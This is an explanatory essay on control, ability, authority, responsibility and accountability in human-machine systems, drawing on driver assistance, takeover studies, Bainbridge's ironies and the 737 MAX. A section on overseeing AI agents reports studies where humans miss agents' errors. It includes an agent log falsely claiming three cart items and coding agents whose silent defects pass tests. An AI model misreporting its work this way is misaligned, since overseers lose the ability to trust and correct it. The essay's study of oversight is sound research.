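# Control, Ability, Responsibility, Authority, Autonomy and Accountability in Human-Machine Systems

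## Six words and the question each answers

A human-machine system consists of one or more people and one or more machines that act together on a situation. Examples are a pilot and an autopilot, a trader and the software that places her orders, and a driver and a car that does part of the driving. Dividing work this way eventually raises six questions, listed here with the usual word for each answer: who steers events (control), who is able to steer them (ability), who is allowed to (authority), who depends on whom (autonomy), whose duty the work is (responsibility), and who must answer for it afterwards (accountability).

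The six words come from different fields. The engineer's sense of control owes most to cybernetics, the study of feedback in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced in a 1948 book. Philosophers had argued about responsibility and freedom long before then, and lawyers have their own uses for authority and accountability. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) put all six into one model in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. They were interested in "meaningful human control", which is roughly control good enough to leave some human morally responsible for what a system does.

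### A driver and a car that steers itself

A driver is on a motorway in a car that automatically maintains its lane, speed and distance from the car ahead. She watches the road, ready to step in. She is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the machine while it runs.

Her car is at Level 2 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in 2014. A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine performs, and SAE's levels run from 0 (none of the driving) to 5 (all of it, everywhere). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education chart of the levels, states that at Level 2 you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and that you must supervise constantly.

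Such cars are already on European roads. In April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised after 18 months of research and testing. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, and on 20 November Italy became the twelfth EU country to allow it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the rules for the whole class in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers "driver control assistance systems". These systems give a driver sustained help with steering and speed but never replace her.

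### The six questions

*Control* is the answer to "who steers events?" Flemisch and colleagues define it as enough influence on a situation to bring it to, or keep it in, a state that the controlling agent prefers. A passenger who shouts "slow down" influences the car's speed but doesn't control it unless the driver reliably obeys. The definition fits both people and machines. Hollnagel and Lind likewise posed the control problem in the same terms for a human operator, a computer, or the two sharing the decisions. A machine "prefers" a state only in the sense that its designers or user chose a target for it, such as the middle of the lane. The preferred state doesn't have to be a good one. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drug dealer, who can control his attack dog as effectively as a police officer controls hers.

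*Ability* concerns who could do it. It is the skill and resources, including time and information, to perceive, choose and act adequately in a given situation. An excellent driver who has been looking at her phone for five seconds still has her skill but lacks the information she needs. UNECE uses a closely related term, "driver disengagement", for the system's finding that the driver currently cannot perceive, plan or decide safely and intervene. This finding is a rough estimate of her ability at that moment, because UNECE concedes that the monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether she is paying attention to the road.

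*Authority* is what an agent is permitted to do. The driver has the physical power to steer across a solid line but no authority to do it. She does have the authority to override the machine, which means replacing its action with her own, and under the UN regulation she may do so at any time by braking, accelerating, steering or changing gear. The car's authority is narrower. In what UNECE calls a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car may propose a lane change but may begin it only after she agrees, even if its sensors and motors could have handled it several seconds earlier.

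*Autonomy* is independence from others. It can mean self-sufficiency, which is doing a task without help, or self-directedness, which is choosing for oneself what to do. The supervised car is fairly self-sufficient on a clear motorway, where it may drive for many minutes without help. It has very little self-directedness, because the driver chose the destination and the top speed. People who call a car "autonomous" often don't say which they mean.

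*Responsibility*, without a qualifier, means a duty that someone assigns beforehand or the moral praise or blame due afterwards. The causal and legal senses need a label. Ice can be causally responsible for a skid, and a court can find a company legally responsible for damage that nobody blames it for. In the supervised car, the driver's duty is to watch and to step in. The manufacturer has duties too, since UNECE requires it to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse and to keep drivers from relying on the system too much.

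*Accountability* is a relation between two parties, in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. After Slovenia recognised the Dutch approval, Slovenian state secretary Marko Dvornik explained that the driver answers for a crash and that the police investigate it as an ordinary road accident, as Slovenske novice's *Tesle bodo pri nas vozile skoraj same, novico pozdravil tudi Elon Musk* reported. The manufacturer answers to the RDW, which made Tesla report on the system every month instead of every year, according to Tesla North's *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026). Responsibility can exist without accountability, as when a driver does her duty by braking for a deer on an empty road at night and nobody ever asks her about it.

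The table gives the answers for one ordinary moment: a clear motorway, the system active, the driver attentive.

| Word | Question | Driver | Car | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Who steers events? | Whether the assistance goes on; everything, once she overrides | Lane position, speed, distance | Nothing at this moment; earlier influence through design |
| Ability | Who could? | All of the driving, given time to react | Steering and speed within its design limits | Designing, testing and correcting the system |
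| Authority | Who may? | Override at any time | Steer, brake and accelerate within approved limits | Sell the approved system |
| Autonomy | Who depends on whom? | Chooses the trip; can drive without the system | Needs supervision; follows goals that others chose | Chooses the design, but needs approval for it |
| Responsibility | Whose duty is it? | Supervise and step in | None | Guard against misuse and overreliance |
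| Accountability | Who must answer? | To the police after a crash | None | To the vehicle authority |

### Agent, part of the task, time

The question "Who is in control of the car?" can't be answered as it stands. DutchNews' *Dutch are first in EU to approve Tesla's FSD driver support tech* (2026) quotes the RDW as insisting that the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control" and, in the next sentence, that drivers need not keep their hands on the wheel as long as they can take over immediately. A reader might fairly wonder how the driver remains in control while the car steers itself.

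The puzzle goes away once each statement names a part of the task. At 14:02 the car controls its position in the lane, and the driver controls whether it continues to do so. Both are true because they concern different parts of the driving. UNECE makes a related distinction between operational functions (the basic actions that move the vehicle, including steering and controlling speed) and tactical functions (planning and deciding on manoeuvres as traffic changes). It groups the two under "dynamic control" and states that, for the purposes of the regulation, only the driver is in charge of dynamic control. This gives her a duty over the whole task but does not settle whether she or the car is turning the wheel.

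The time matters just as much. Suppose the driver looks down at her phone at 14:03. The car still controls its lane position, and she still has the authority to override it and the duty to supervise it. But her ability to step in has dropped sharply, and with it her control over what happens if a lorry swerves. An authority such as the RDW can make it true that she "remains responsible" by announcing it, but "must always remain in control" is a demand, and whether she meets it depends on what she is doing at that moment.

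The words apply at different times. Ability and control apply at the moment of action. Someone sets authority beforehand, and accountability comes afterward. Responsibility can be a duty to do something in the future, or praise or blame for something in the past. Autonomy is harder to place in time because it can describe driving on a single stretch of road or a standing arrangement between driver and car.

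US flight rules cover the whole sequence in three short paragraphs. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and is the final authority on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. The drafters gave this permission in advance, for emergencies they could not foresee, and required the pilot to send a written report of what she did if the aviation administrator asks for one.

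### Decisions from outside the car

The driver can change hardly any of her entries in the table while travelling at 120 kilometres an hour. Other people decided most of them earlier and will revise them later.

Designers decide what the machine can do and under what conditions a person may use it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Tesla's system requires drivers to complete a tutorial and a quiz before first activating it. If the driver ignores its attention warnings, it switches off and returns the steering to her. If she still does not respond, it is meant to bring the car to a controlled stop. Employers distribute authority among their staff. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires one class of airline to list in its operator's manual each person it authorises to exercise operational control over its flights.

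Lawmakers can change the human's role without changing the machine. Tesla's robotaxis run without supervision in parts of some American cities, but those in the San Francisco Bay Area all carry safety drivers because California's rules require them, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). French law ties the driver's criminal liability to control, lifting it only while an automated driving system exercises dynamic control of the vehicle. SeniorActu's *La conduite autonome de Tesla était jugée trop risquée* points out that a Level 2 system never does. SAE International's *Automated Driving* describes SAE's levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", so anyone who argues that a driver is liable because a system is Level 2 must also cite a statute.

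Tesla shares the decision about the product's name with outside bodies. UNECE warns that misleading terms may lead drivers to overestimate a system, and the RDW assessed and approved the change to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on the car's display and in its manual.

Flemisch and colleagues call this kind of influence indirect control, or control from the past. People write rules, then train other people in them or build them into machines. Someone later acts on those rules in a particular situation, and a court may look at the result. Flemisch and colleagues also think that with enough time and complexity between the rule and the event, most of those involved would stop calling this control. That seems right under the definition above, because a designer's influence, though real, amounts to control only if it is enough to keep the later situation where the designer wanted it.

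### Child, horse and co-pilot

None of these distinctions depends on computers. Suppose a parent and a small child cross a busy road hand in hand. The child can walk and can pull hard enough to change their path, but she cannot judge the speed of a car, so she has no say in when they cross. The parent decides, and can pick her up and run if necessary. If something goes wrong, people will hold the parent wholly responsible, even for a step the child took. The child has influence, and perhaps even control for a second, while the parent has authority and responsibility.

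A horse is stronger and faster than its rider, and in sudden danger it may leap aside before she has noticed anything, so for some purposes it has the greater ability. The rider still has the authority. She can ride on a tight rein and direct nearly every step, or give the horse a loose rein and let it pick its own way over rough ground. The loose rein gives the horse more autonomy but shifts little of the responsibility, most of which stays with the rider. The owner or breeder bears some responsibility only if the horse behaves in a way that nobody should have to expect.

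The comparison with cars has a history. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Flemisch and colleagues quote, required every driver to be able at all times "to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". They also trace SAE's levels, through a German working group, to a scale that researchers had derived from the relationship between rider and horse.

In a cockpit with two pilots, one flies and the other assists. When they swap, the pilot taking over announces it and the other confirms, so that both know who has control. The captain has the authority to take over at any time. Captains usually have more experience, though the co-pilot may well be the better pilot on a given approach. If an inexperienced co-pilot causes an accident, people usually hold the captain responsible as well.

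American law separates some of these concepts and combines others. Yodice, in *Who's really in charge?*, quotes the federal definition of the pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the flight, has been designated before or during it, and holds the appropriate rating. Authority and responsibility go to one person, and the rating serves as evidence of ability. The definition does not specify who operates the controls. For airline captains, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) goes further and gives the captain "full control and authority" over the other crew members and their duties, even duties the captain holds no certificate to perform. A rule can give someone authority over work she couldn't do herself, but it cannot give her control in the sense defined here, because control depends on what she is able to bring about.

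One concept implies another if there could be no case of the first without the second, so a single counterexample refutes a claim of implication. A tendency is weaker because it allows exceptions. Seniority and skill go together in most cockpits, even though the occasional co-pilot is brilliant. Other claims are about what *should* go together. Engineers have proposed rules that rank ability, authority and responsibility, and a system that breaks them is badly designed but still possible. In the case of the driver and her car, the question is which of the six concepts imply others and which merely tend to go together. People who mistake a tendency for an implication will reason from "she may override" to "she can", or from "the car was steering" to "she had no duty to watch".

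## Ability and control

Control implies ability, but ability does not imply control. The easiest way to see why is to take a single act of control apart.

### The control loop

To keep her car in the middle of a lane, a driver perceives where it is, chooses a correction, turns the wheel, and watches the result. She uses what she sees to choose the next correction, so the steps form a loop. A lane-keeping machine runs the same loop with a camera, a program and a motor. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a similar loop, "observe, orient, decide, act", which analysts use to rank machines by how much of it they can complete without a person.

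Each step can fail while the others work. In thick fog, the driver can still steer but can't see where to go. If she sees brake lights ahead but doesn't grasp that the traffic has stopped, she doesn't decide to brake, even though her brakes work. If her brakes have failed, she can perceive and choose correctly, but the car doesn't slow down. If she sets the wheel straight and then closes her eyes, a gust of wind can push the car out of its lane without her knowing.

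In closed-loop control, the controller observes the effect of an action and uses it to choose the next one. In open-loop control, the controller predicts what an action will do and acts without checking the result. A cook who sets a timer and leaves the kitchen is using open-loop control, which works as long as the oven heats as usual.

Skilled operators often act without waiting to see the result of each adjustment. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites studies of operators moving an industrial process to a new output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to the target, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below. Someone who doesn't know the plant well has to wait for the result of each action, and when the result looks wrong, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged the adjustment. In an emergency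 there may be no time to wait, so an operator who has lost this skill may be unable to control the process quickly enough.

### Influence that falls short

Influence amounts to control only if there is enough of it. For a car closing on the one ahead, the amount needed can be calculated. Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the car behind is 10 m/s faster, and the car in front keeps its speed. The time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is 4 seconds. To avoid a crash, the driver behind must brake at a rate of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, or 1.25 m/s². If she brakes at 1 m/s², she influences the crash by making it later and gentler, but she doesn't control whether it happens. If she brakes at 1.5 m/s², she slows to the other car's speed with almost 7 metres left between them.

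In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) selected 6,206 moments from driving on real roads when a driver took over from an assistance system while following a lane or another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

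Wang and Zhou derive that time-to-collision starts to rise only once the braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is 2.5 m/s² in the example above. A driver in that example who brakes at 1.5 m/s² is doing enough, even though her time-to-collision keeps falling at first. The falling values therefore do not show that four drivers in five lacked control. Wang and Zhou also estimate that about three quarters of the closing conflicts resolved within five seconds. The data do show that a driver's first touch of the pedal is a poor sign that she has regained control. At that point she has only begun to influence the outcome, and whether her influence is enough depends on what the car does over the next few seconds.

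### General and specific ability

Control requires ability, because someone who cannot perceive, choose or act adequately can reach the state she wants only by luck, and she won't be able to stay there. This holds even for a taxi passenger who can't drive. She controls where the taxi goes because she can direct a driver who follows instructions, and the driver is one of her resources.

Ability isn't sufficient for control, because a person may not use that ability. A driver who could easily brake in time, but assumes the car will do it and keeps her foot away from the brake, has no control over whether the car stops. She would have control if she were ready to brake when the car didn't.

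Philosophers distinguish a general ability, which a person keeps across situations, from a specific ability to do something here and now. "She is able to brake" could mean either. A pianist on a train with no piano still has the general ability to play but lacks the specific one. A driver needs specific ability to control an emergency, but a driving licence is evidence of general ability.

Suppose the motorway driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a stationary obstacle becomes visible 60 metres ahead. Her time budget, the time left before the car reaches the obstacle, is 60 ÷ 30 = 2 seconds. She is looking at her phone and needs 2.5 seconds to look up, recognise the obstacle and start braking, so the car hits it before she touches the pedal. She is as skilled a driver as she was a minute ago, but she can't brake in time.

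Even this overstates what the driver can do, because a car doesn't stop the moment its driver brakes. Under hard braking at 8 m/s², it travels another 56 metres. An attentive driver who reacts in one second has only 30 metres left for braking and still hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s unless she steers round it. Braking alone lets her influence how bad the crash is but not control whether it happens. To stop in time, she would have had to see the obstacle from 86 metres away, and the distracted driver would have had to see it from 131 metres.

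### How long drivers take

The 2.5 seconds are invented but plausible. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or a critical event to the driver's intervention. The mean takeover times from 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds overall and 2.25 seconds in the urgent conditions. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, but drivers on the road get no practice attempt.

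Mean take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the experiment with the longest mean, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they probably took that long because they had the time, not because they needed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future studies to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

There are other reasons to be careful with these averages. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture by two of the same researchers, point out that participants know they are in an experiment, and that the mean hides the slow individuals, who are the ones likely to crash. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), who reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that the times have a long tail on the slow side, so a car that allows only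 the average time will give many drivers too little. In one study they cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79.

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. If the buffer is very long, however, drivers may treat the early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Takeover time therefore ends when the driver begins to influence the car, so it is a lower limit on the time the driver needs to gain control.

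Some cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean takeover time in Zhang's 520 conditions, so a driver who waits for the warning has almost no chance of taking over in time, however well she drives.

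### Bainbridge's ironies

All of this assumes that the operator still has her general ability and lacks only time or attention. Bainbridge argued that automation can erode that ability too. In her account, designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. This arrangement damages every step of the control loop.

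Perception is the first ability to fail. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The machine may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

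To choose actions well, an operator needs to know how the process behaves and what it is doing at the moment. People learn how a process behaves by using it, and forget when they don't. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has to choose without that preparation. Her physical skill has also faded, so a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced, and she takes over just when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Better automation makes these takeovers rarer, so she has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

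Bainbridge also identified a problem that practice cannot solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the person monitoring it cannot check those decisions as they happen. The monitor can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear what that check is worth, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible.

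She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, simulators, alarms, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, mostly of process control and aviation. Later evidence from cars supports her conclusion but complicates her explanation. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 crashed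 while looking at the object.

These drivers were watching, and they can't have lost the skill of braking in half an hour. The loop broke at the step of choosing, because they saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. More practice at the controls would probably not have helped them, but knowing that this car would not stop on this occasion might have. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) followed up 54 of the participants and identified three patterns in their earlier driving behaviour that were associated with crashing, so a car might be able to detect some of this loss of specific ability in advance.

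Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that Bainbridge's point extends well beyond automation. Training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problem they were meant to solve when their designers treat human variability as a defect, because people improvise to cover the gaps in any plan. Their starkest case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training to fly it, but software the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. The pilots were qualified, but nobody had given them the knowledge to handle that situation.

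Another response is to swap the roles, so that the human drives and the automation intervenes only if a camera detects that she is distracted. Researchers including De Winter tested this design with 91 participants in a driving simulator. It keeps the driver in practice, but she gives up much of the convenience that people buy the automation for.

### Do overseers notice the errors?

People who check the output of AI systems usually have minutes to respond, while a driver has seconds. If specific ability depended only on having enough time, the people checking AI output should do well.

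In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a technology firm an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, in this case in a web browser. Participants could edit its plan, take over the browser and veto important actions. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart, although the cart held two.

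The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from no effect with so few people. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

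In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. They readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some failed to perceive the defect because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed it, while others had the evidence but misread it.

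Silent defects matter because developers may trust tests that miss them. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. Users seem aware of the problem. In a survey for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 of them rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, although this was their impression and not a measured detection rate.

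Some results from medicine are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial with pathologists, AI assistance reduced accuracy in only 0.6% of observations and improved it more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38, about 7% of the total. Time pressure did not change how often the AI led them to a wrong answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

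Neither percentage measures how well doctors catch the AI's errors, because both are shares of *all* cases. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a doctor always follows it, it can mislead her in at most 1% of cases, a low rate even though she provides no oversight. Measuring detection requires counting only the cases in which the AI was wrong. Even if doctors perform better with AI than without it, they may add nothing to what the AI achieves alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 in which doctors working with AI had no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

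An overseer can always check an AI's work by redoing the whole task. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants asked to oversee an AI that graded tests mostly started grading the tests themselves. This may well catch errors, but it uses up the labour that the AI was supposed to save. Bainbridge had already described an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator kept making the decisions herself and also had to check the computer.

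### Presence in the loop

The first common confusion takes a person's presence for control. The argument goes like this:

1. A person reviews and approves everything the system does, so there is a human in the loop.
2. A human in the loop controls the outcome.
3. Therefore a human controls the outcome.

"In the loop" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means that the procedure has a place for her and the system waits for her click. In the second, it has to mean that she completes the control loop by perceiving what matters, choosing on that basis, acting with enough effect, and seeing whether it worked. If the phrase has the first meaning throughout, premise 2 is false, and if it has the second, nobody has yet shown that premise 1 is true, because a record of clicks is not evidence that she completes the control loop. A US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons,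 which Firlej and Taeihagh quote, said that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

Nothing happens without the approver's consent, so she can stop everything. If the preferred state is "the system does nothing", she has full control over it. But people who cite the human in the loop usually want bad actions stopped and good ones let through, so she must be able to tell them apart. Permission to override doesn't give her that ability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) states that reviewing an agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors.

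A test would instead have to show that if the system went wrong, this person would notice in time and correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this into errors that are detectable, an overseer who can identify them, and interventions that work. All three can be measured. A tester can hide known errors among correct outputs and count how many the overseer catches while there is still time to act, how many correct outputs she wrongly stops, and how often her correction works. The errors should be about as rare as in normal use, since people who expect a fault in every second case will look much harder than people who have seen none for a month. A test of the motorway driver would have to include drivers who react slowly as well as average ones. They would be taking over for the first time, after a long uneventful stretch, and would have to brake or steer hard enough within the warning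 time the car actually gives.

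## Authority, override and the handover of control

Authority is permission, and two kinds matter when people and machines share a task. The first is permission to control. The driver on the motorway may steer, and so may her car while its lane-keeping is on. The second, change authority, is permission to change who controls what. The driver uses it when she switches lane-keeping on or off or overrides it by braking.

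### Who may change the division of control

A machine can be allowed to control something without being allowed to change how control is divided between it and the human. Inagaki (2016) lists the roles that SAE gave the driver and the car at Level 2 in 2016. The car handles steering and speed, but the driver decides when it should, and the car must disengage immediately when she asks.

Some machines may propose a change in who has control but not make it. HAVEit, a European research project of around 2010, built cars with three modes. In one the driver did most of the driving, in another the car kept its speed and distance, and in the last the car did nearly all the driving. The car could suggest a different mode, but normally only the driver could switch. However, the car could take more control to brake in an emergency, or if the driver ignored escalating alarms. It could also start handing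 control back if it was approaching conditions it couldn't manage, or if it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted.

The drowsiness rule looks odd because it offers control to a driver just when she is least able to use it. The designers based it on her responsibility for the driving, not her ability. It is tolerable only because the car kept driving until she responded.

Aircraft have finer gradations of authority. The collision-avoidance system on airliners issues instructions to climb or descend. The older version can't fly the manoeuvre, so the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies it by hand. The pilot may refuse if there is a definite reason to. A newer version passes the instruction to the autopilot, which carries it out without waiting for the pilot. Some aircraft respond to a loss of cabin pressure with a warning and a countdown, then descend rapidly unless the crew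 cancels the descent or takes the controls, so a lack of response counts as permission. On some twin-engined aircraft, if one engine loses thrust during take-off, a computer immediately moves the rudder to keep the aircraft on the runway. It also moves the pilots' pedals so that the pilots can feel what it is doing.

One easily overlooked kind of change authority is the machine's permission to give up control. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The pilot who took over sometimes overcorrected, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. The autopilot's designers had allowed it to hand over control without any check that the pilots were ready to fly the aircraft.

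### Two meanings of "control authority"

Flight engineers use "control authority" to mean the force that an actuator or a control surface can exert. A rudder "runs out of authority" when it has turned as far as it can and the aircraft still doesn't turn enough. Researchers who study cooperation between humans and machines use the same term to mean permission to control.

Work on cars mixes the two meanings. *Highly Automated Driving*, a study of how to return the steering to a driver, varies what it calls the level of haptic authority, which is roughly how forcefully the steering motor acts on the wheel against the driver's hands. The study describes the result as a transition of control authority. But the motor's force and the car's permissions can change independently, so "physical power" is a clearer name for the force. A regulator can forbid a car to change lanes, for example, without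 weakening its motor.

Physical power and permission usually go together, because designers give the strongest controls to whoever is supposed to make the final decision. When power and permission are separated, someone may be allowed to stop a machine but unable to do so.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* explains that these engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft feel like earlier 737s to a pilot flying by hand.

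According to Fortune (2020), a single failed sensor triggered MCAS in each crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could pull back on the control column, but this moves the elevators, which are smaller surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. The further MCAS tilts the stabiliser, the harder the pilots have to pull and the less the elevators can counteract the tilt.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) gives the dates and deaths.

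The captains had final authority over their flights throughout. Nobody had authorized MCAS to overrule a pilot who wanted the nose up, but it was physically able to, and it did so whenever the sensor reading met its conditions.

The pilots could also remove that power with two cockpit switches that cut off the motor moving the stabiliser. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* recounts that a different crew had prevented a crash the night before by using them in similar circumstances. The machine was therefore stronger than the pilots only until somebody worked out that it was moving the nose and switched off its motor.

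That was hard to work out. Indonesian investigators quoted by The Phnom Penh Post found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included any information about MCAS. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. But Fortune reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in 2012.

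Some of the blame fell on people other than Boeing. AirlineRatings reports that the Lion Air crew didn't follow the procedure for switching off the stabiliser motor, and AVweb notes serious weaknesses in the first officer's training record. The previous night's crew did stop MCAS, but Boeing's safety case depended on ordinary crews doing so reliably, which one success doesn't show. The Indonesian transport safety committee, KNKT, analysed Boeing's assumptions about response times separately from its assumptions about how crews would relieve the forces on the column in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). AirlineRatings quotes the committee's finding that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but proved wrong.

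### The case for human final authority

Human-centred automation is an approach that developed largely in aviation. It requires, with good reason, that humans have final authority over the automation when the two disagree.

A person may know something that the sensors can't detect. For example, a police officer may be waving a driver across a solid line, or a pilot may be able to see the aircraft that the collision alarm is warning about. A machine with a faulty sensor can also repeat the same mistake, as MCAS did, and a person who can switch it off provides a check that doesn't depend on that sensor. If Boeing had left out the cutout switches because pilots sometimes misuse them, the crew on the night before the Lion Air crash couldn't have used them to stop MCAS. Letting the person override the machine also settles disputes quickly, which matters when there are only seconds to act. And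 if people will hold the operator responsible for the outcome, it seems unfair to let a machine lock her out of the decision.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, accept much of this but deny that the rule holds in every context. People may fail to notice a danger, misunderstand it, or understand it but have no time to act. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine that detects its operator is late should do nothing because nobody has told it to act. They note that the 1968 Vienna Convention would rule out automatic emergency braking if it means that the driver must always be in control.

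### When a machine should act unasked

The main example is a car ahead that brakes hard while the driver behind does nothing. A computer in the second car classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If she isn't, it either warns her or applies the brakes itself. The question is whether warning or automatic braking prevents more crashes.

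Let *h* be the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, *n* the probability that it recognises that an inactive driver is inactive, and *r* the probability that a driver who gets a warning acts on it. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two recognition steps fail independently, and that the warning or the brakes always work once the computer triggers them. When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the probabilities of avoiding a crash are:

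- with a warning: *h* × *n* × *r*
- with automatic braking: *h* × *n*

Since *r* can't be more than 1, automatic braking is never worse than a warning, and it is better whenever some drivers don't respond. With invented values of 0.95 for *h*, 0.98 for *n* and 0.7 for *r*, automatic braking avoids the crash in about 93% of cases and a warning avoids it in about 65%. A less accurate computer would lower both figures, but automatic braking would still avoid more crashes.

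The result follows almost directly from the set-up, in which a warning has one more step that can fail than automatic braking does. That assumption is realistic. But the formula counts every braking action as successful, even though a car that is already too close will crash whoever brakes. It also leaves out what happens when the computer is wrong.

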